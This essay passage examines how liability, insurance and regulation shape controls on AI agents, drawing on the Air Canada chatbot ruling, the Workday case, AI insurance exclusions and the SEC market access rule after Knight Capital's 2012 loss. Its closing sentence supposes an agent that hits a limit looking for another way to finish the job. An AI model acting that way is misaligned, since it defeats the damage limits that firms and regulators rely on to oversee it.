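In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after traveling. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

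The decision binds no other court. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an agent might have issued the refund itself. The case also shows why liability can be a weak incentive. Most customers would not take an airline to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, so an airline could make the same mistake with many customers and have to compensate only one.

California has made the tribunal's main point law. Since January 2026, a company that develops, modifies or uses AI can't defend itself there by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

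Courts might hold vendors responsible for agents, so Nandakumara went too far in telling Zorz that courts and regulators hold only the organization that switched an agent on responsible for it. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling only allowed the claim to continue, but it left open the possibility that a vendor would have to pay. If vendors and customers share the loss, each has less reason to pay for limits than if it bore the whole loss, unless their contract makes one of them responsible.

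### What insurers cover

Liability gives firms a reason to control their agents, but insurance can remove that reason if the premium is the same with or without the controls. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, and spending $8,000 a year on better permissions and backups would cut the chance to 0.5%. The controls would prevent an average loss of $15,000 a year, which is more than they cost. An insurer that inspected them could cut the firm's premium from $20,000 to $5,000, and the firm would keep them. If the insurer charged $20,000 either way, the firm would save $8,000 a year by dropping them.

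Some insurers have avoided the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for policies that protect executives and professionals against lawsuits. An exclusion leaves the firm to bear the loss, which gives it more reason to limit its agents. But it does little to restrain a firm that would go bankrupt before paying a large claim.

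Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify, but one that stayed at 95% would not. Another company, AIUC, audits agents against its own standard and also offers insurance.

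These products reward testing more directly than they reward human approval. They may also be hard to price, because insurers normally estimate future claims from past ones, and a firm's past claims become a poorer guide when it replaces its model. An insurer with little data might well ask for human approval because it is familiar, but would have reason to stop once claims showed that approval made no difference.

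### The precedent of electronic trading

US stock trading offers a precedent for what regulators do when machines become too fast for people to approve each action. People once handled every order, but by the late 2000s computers were sending orders faster than anyone could read them. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without the broker checking them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cited an estimate that this "naked access" made up 38% of daily trading in US stocks. Checks took time, so traders who competed on speed had reason to choose brokers that skipped them.

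In November 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which made checks compulsory without bringing back human approval. A broker must have automated controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

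The limits cover a firm's total exposure as well as single orders. Similarly, a daily limit on an agent's total refunds would restrict the loss from a series of small wrong refunds, which a cap on each refund can't do.

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US stocks, showed what can happen without such a limit. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers. On August 1, 2012, incoming orders set off old, unused code on the eighth, which kept buying and selling because it didn't register when an order was complete. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

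People had a chance to prevent it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the company hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. The main tool for monitoring Knight's positions had no automatic alarms, so someone had to watch the screen. Engineers trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

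The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement of the rule. The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the threat of such a fine added little to Knight's existing reasons to be careful. Knight stood to bear any such loss itself, yet it hadn't installed a simple check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. Making firms pay for their mistakes may therefore not be enough to prevent mistakes they haven't foreseen. Making controls compulsory wasn't enough either, since the rule had been in force for about a year when the loss occurred.

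If regulators treated agents the same way, firms could stop requiring human approval for individual actions but would have to keep automatic limits on the damage, such as a maximum number of deletions per hour. An executive would have to certify that the limits worked. Firms couldn't compete by removing the limits, because their rivals would be under the same rule. Some AI vendors have already begun a similar shift toward limiting damage.

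Agents would be harder to regulate in this way. A stock order has a price and a size, so a program can recognize many bad orders from those numbers alone, but it can't judge from numbers alone whether an agent was right to turn down an insurance claim. Stock orders also pass through licensed brokers, so the SEC can require the brokers to run the checks. Agents work through email, databases and thousands of other services, and no single regulator oversees all of those services. Knight's program repeated one mistake until somebody stopped it, whereas an agent that hits a limit may look for another way to finish the job.
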